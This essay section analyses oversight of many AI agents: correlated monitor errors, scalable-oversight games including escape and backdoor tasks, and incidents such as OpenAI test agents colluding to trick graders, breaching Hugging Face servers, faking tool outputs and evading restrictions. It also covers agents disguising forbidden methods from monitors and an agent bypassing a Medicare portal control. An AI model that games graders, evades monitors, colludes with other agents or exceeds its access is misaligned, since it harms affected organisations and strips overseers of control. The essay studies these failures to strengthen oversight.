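Harm that involves agents in different branches is harder to find. In an earlier example, one agent reads a confidential file and another sends an email, and each action looks harmless on its own. If the company assigns agents to monitors at random, any two agents have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a monitor and a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a supervisor. In the other 99 per cent of cases, only the person at the top oversees both, and that person's summary will include neither action. Putting agents that work together under one monitor would help, provided the company knows which ones do.

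Losses also compound between layers, as they do across Ellen's five tasks of control. If each of the three layers catches 90 per cent of the problems that reach it, the person will recognise only 73 per cent of the original problems. Monitors can avoid some of these losses by pausing an agent without asking anyone, but a mistaken monitor can then stop useful work.

Reading the full record instead of a summary is also unreliable. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research by AI agents at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

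Chen and colleagues tried to make summaries trustworthy by having a second AI system, the monitor, check them. Each research agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. The monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. This makes it harder for a summary to mislead, but it relies on the monitor not making the same mistakes as the agent.

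### A hundred similar monitors

Engineers often get reliable results from unreliable parts by using many of them, as with majority voting among copies of a file. This works well only if the parts fail independently. Suppose an overseer averages the danger ratings that *n* monitors give to an action. Let ρ be the correlation between any two monitors' errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If the monitors are equally accurate, their average is as good as the average of this many independent monitors:

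*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 monitors are equivalent to about three independent ones (100 ÷ 30.7), and a million would be equivalent to hardly any more.

The result can be even worse for an overseer that acts on any single alarm. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. In 30 per cent of cases all the monitors react identically, and in the rest they react independently, which again gives a correlation of 0.3. Together, 100 such monitors miss 3 per cent of harmful actions, while two fully independent monitors would miss only 1 per cent.

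Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

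Those percentages aren't correlations, so they can't go into the formula. But in a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, 100 models are worth about one and a half independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because an eccentric human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

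Models from the same company tended to share more errors on the leaderboards, but using monitors from several companies doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after accounting for which company made each model. An overseer that chooses the most accurate monitors may therefore end up with the ones whose errors overlap most. Shared errors also distort grading, since a model will mark another's wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. In the leaderboard data, models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

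*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether voting among models improves accuracy on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Yet at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. An overseer could make use of this by investigating disagreements instead of outvoting the minority, though this takes more work and can't help when all the models agree on a wrong answer. An overseer would probably gain more by combining checks that work in different ways, such as a model that reads logs and a simple program that counts payments.

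### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The systems that most need oversight may be more capable than any AI that people trust to oversee them. "Scalable oversight" usually means methods by which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this works from four games played by language models. In each game, one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it.

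They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. Each model had one score for general ability, taken from a public ranking, and separate scores for how well it played each side of each game. From the relation between these scores, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability:

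| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two AI debaters argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

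These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, and the system to be overseen is 800 points ahead. Overseeing it directly succeeds one time in eleven. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and all four succeed 33 per cent of the time. Adding more steps would make each one easier, but the overall chance of success would start to fall because more steps would have to succeed.

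Some results were more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved a model's play more as overseer than as opponent. Backdoor Code showed the reverse, but mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

The low success rates are only weak evidence about real oversight. The games were simple, and Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive instead of studying models that had become deceptive on their own. They calculated the results of nested oversight from single games, without running a chain of overseers. The overseers also had to outthink their opponents, which isn't always necessary. For example, a spending cap works just as well against a cleverer agent, as long as the agent can't change or avoid it.

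Engels and colleagues also point out that risk accumulates when oversight is repeated, as it did in the earlier example with a constant yearly chance of failure. If each new generation of AI brings a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below one half by the seventh generation.

### Does the regress end?

Even if every layer works well in practice, proving that it will keep working may be impossible. Gumbau Mezquita extends the results discussed earlier on verifying a single system to a tower in which each general AI supervises the one below. The theorem assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself by a fixed rule that meets the earlier conditions, such as making at least one safe program unsafe.

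Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide in advance, for every possible supervisor, whether it will still supervise correctly after its next rewrite. Adding another supervisor above it raises the same question about the new one. However many layers are added, the top supervisor remains uncertified, and every guarantee about the systems below depends on it.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using simpler supervisors wouldn't avoid this, because a supervisor that inspects only a fixed part of a system's behaviour can miss a harmful change in the rest. To represent all the behaviour of a general AI, a supervisor would have to be equally general.

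That explains why a supervisor might have to be general, but not why it would have to rewrite itself, which the proof also requires. A company could freeze a general-purpose model and put it at the top of the tower, so that there would be no next version to verify. Someone would still have to show that the frozen model supervises well, which may be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't rule that out for a particular model. However, an evolving population can keep producing variants until one evades the frozen supervisor.

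The theorem also concerns exact guarantees, not probabilities. Under it, a supervisor that would fail once in a million years counts the same as one that will fail tomorrow, because nobody can certify either in advance. A tower can therefore be very reliable and use few resources without providing the certainty that the theorem rules out.

### Repairing known failures

An overseer also has to correct the problems it finds, and AI systems are already good at this when somebody can measure the problem. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known failures of small language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

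For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In one comparison, agents that worked with a single benchmark found a method that didn't carry over, so having several measures of the same failure seems to matter.

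The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

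In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, by creating training data for it. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. This is a practical success for scalable oversight, but the two models were close in ability, and the weaker one could measure every failure it had to fix.

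Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, it had tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the monitor. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitors noticed, and the final reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

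### Finding unknown failures

An agent that improves a score can do nothing about a failure that has no score. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation because some failures are new, and others seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test for them. In the pump-seal story, such agents might greatly reduce all fifty listed pollutants. The fifty-first compound would not affect their scores, and they might accidentally increase it.

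Somebody therefore has to decide which problems deserve attention before there is a benchmark for them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals that an AI had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and the rest did about as well as guessing.

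Fable 5 did better with more thinking, rising from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest. But Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this task. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score five points above or below 50 per cent, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

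The test has other limits. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53 per cent of the time, so even experts find these judgements difficult. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may overlook the research that turns out to matter.

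These results suggest that AI overseers currently add much more capacity for known failures than for unknown ones. Progress on known failures could be dangerous if it makes people too confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next AI is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Research agents share weights, training and data, so many studies may appear to confirm one another when they all contain the same error. Human researchers share biases too, but probably have less in common than copies of one model do.

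Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of past generations of AI to predict which new failures the next generation will have. They also suggest a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full benchmark, so that research agents could start work on it soon after somebody noticed it. A response this quick would help greatly with failures that people can survive a few times, but would come too late for one that is irreversible the first time.

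## What has happened when people oversaw many AI agents?

Chen and colleagues' agents repaired failures that already had benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI faced a failure that didn't fit its usual incident categories, when hundreds of agents it was testing broke into another company's servers. It is one of the few well-documented cases in which people lost control of a large group of agents. In a case like this, we can ask whether the overseer sensed the effect, understood it, had a response available and used it in time.

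### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It tested the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't plan to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

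*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

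The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

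OpenAI's report also describes a series of warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What people or alarms picked up | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
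| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the internal service under the agents' traffic | Replaced the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

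OpenAI's sensors had therefore worked well before the attack, but the company didn't understand what they had found. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that it existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. The company could have stopped the tests at any time, but did so only more than eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. In the last five and a half hours of that delay, agents in a separate test took over more of OpenAI's own systems.

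OpenAI's overseers didn't end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI established that its own models were responsible.

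Hugging Face did better than OpenAI, although it couldn't see the agents' messages or reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let attackers test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. Defenders therefore face more variety, have less time and need more bandwidth. But Hugging Face didn't need a separate response to each action, because revoking stolen credentials blocked many different actions at once, much as the five-second pause in E-mini trading covered anything the traders might do. The response limited the damage, though it came too late to protect the code.

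### What agents do in groups

Wijk and colleagues also measured how the agents behaved as a group. They analysed 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that sent each one. They estimate that the agents in their data produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

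Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon divided up the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point taken on work that came from a single coordinating agent. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could only help others. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

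Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this division of work. But nobody ran the same tests without a message board, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour the board caused. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join it, which suggests that persistence mattered too.

In an experiment published in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language-model agents in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a shared list and earned a reward if they chose the same one. Agents remembered only a few of their own recent rounds and weren't told they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on shared names without a leader. They could also develop a strong bias toward certain names even when individual agents showed none.

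A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose every agent is equally likely to start with A or B, and agents then meet in pairs. Two agents that match keep their choice. Two that disagree both end up with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. After one round, 55 per cent of agents choose A, and after ten rounds, 89 per cent do. An auditor who asked each agent for its initial choice would find no preference.

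Choosing names is harmless and very different from breaking into servers. The experiment shows that checking every agent separately can miss a property of the group, but it doesn't show how often such properties are dangerous.

### Reading what the agents wrote

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if they averaged only one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years.

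The three investigators had six days, so they had no realistic alternative to giving most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they often made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, so the investigators faced the problem of shared blind spots. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

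Communication was more manageable during the attack. The agents sent about 580 messages and files an hour, which ten reviewers could have handled if each checked one a minute. Most would have been hard to understand because the agents used dense abbreviations. But even without understanding them, an overseer could have seen that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, which was itself a reason to stop the test.

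At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that agents had faked. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a log is accurate if the agents can alter what goes into it.

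### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a single OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

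The response was much slower than in the Hugging Face case. Documents released by the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, give these dates in Australian time:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 |
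| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of agent runs. A person checking one run per minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to check a billion, so bandwidth was a constraint. But OpenAI could review the runs with AI, and it started doing so only after another failure, the Hugging Face incident.

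More bandwidth wouldn't have shortened the reporting delay of at least 29 days. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and could have described it in a short email. The delay may have come from legal checks, internal priorities or reluctance to publish bad news, but the documents don't show which. When OpenAI did send an email, it went to an inbox for tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

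The government also failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The portal had a control that refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around it. No harm is known to have grown during the delay, but the weakness was still there on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and other attackers could have used it in the meantime.

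### How good is Anthropic's monitoring?

Anthropic published an assessment that judged the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend, to be low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that claim in October and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

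METR called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR's doubt is justified, a reassuring result from these methods tells us little, like the message "I am well" from the soldier whose captors allowed no other message. METR's reason for judging the risk low will also weaken as models become more capable, unless the monitoring improves.

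*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the assessment, notes that Anthropic also missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected Anthropic's rating for chemical and biological risks. In another case, listed in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic, models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe. That would make the monitoring easier to evade.

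### Was there too little variety or bandwidth?

One part of the Hugging Face incident fits a shortage of variety well, because OpenAI had no response ready for disturbances it had not already seen. On 5 and 6 July, it blocked the weaknesses in its internal service that agents had used. After the tests resumed on 7 July, agents got around the new restrictions in about a day, and they later exploited a previously unknown weakness.

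OpenAI could have avoided this by cutting the agents off from the service entirely, which it did on 20 July and which did not require predicting every weakness. But broad controls can block useful work, and the company had preferred a narrower response because some research needed the service.

Weak isolation explains more of the incident. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared a service where they could leave messages, so a problem in one could spread to hundreds. The tests also included tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended, which gave them an incentive to cheat. Fixing the tasks and separating the agents would have removed much of the problem before any monitor had to interpret it.

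The decision on 27 June was mainly a failure of judgement and communication. A faster alert wouldn't have helped much if staff still concluded that the test could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It has also expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

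Limited bandwidth mattered most when people had to search old records. It probably made detection slower in the Medicare case, and it forced Wijk and colleagues to rely on unreliable AI readers. It does little to explain why OpenAI took no action when its staff already had evidence of a message board.

### Did the agents evolve?

A large group of agents can cause serious trouble without evolving. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test schedule determined how many agents ran, and there is no evidence that agents got more copies because they joined the attack. The agents were not an evolving population in that sense, though their working practices came closer to being one.

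Personal mailboxes are the clearest example of a practice that varied, lasted and spread because it was useful. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently reinvented the idea because the main list of messages had become too crowded. More mailboxes appeared, and one agent explicitly adopted the convention because it would have fewer entries to search. Its mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Agents that arrived after 13 July also picked up the earlier group's method of signing messages.

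The agents invented these practices deliberately and could choose what to copy. Wijk and colleagues didn't measure whether better practices were consistently copied more. Their evidence shows that useful practices can spread within days, but Cadotte requires more evidence to call this evolution.

Training provides stronger evidence of selection. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools and access they weren't supposed to have. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. In this breeder scenario, people controlled the selection and accidentally favoured behaviour they didn't want.

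It may also explain why replacing the internal service on 6 July didn't solve the problem. The replacement erased the old messages, but the research model had trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board. OpenAI thinks this training probably made improvising a board a more obvious idea to the agents. If so, the tendency to improvise one remained in the model's weights after the replacement.

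None of these cases tests substrate-needs convergence, because the agents still depended on hardware that people maintained.

### The missing successes

Overseers' failures are easier to count than their successes. A break-in leads to announcements, investigations and news reports, but few people hear about an agent that a monitor stops in its first minute. Hugging Face's defence became public only because the attack had partly succeeded. A review of billions of runs found the Medicare breach. Most of those runs presumably harmed nobody, although a review can miss harmful ones.

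We therefore can't estimate from these cases how often oversight fails. Suppose overseers stop 999 of 1,000 dangerous attempts and the public hears only about the other one. The public record would look the same if they had faced just one attempt and failed to stop it. We could tell these situations apart only if companies published how many attempts they stopped, how quickly, and how many planted test cases their monitors missed.
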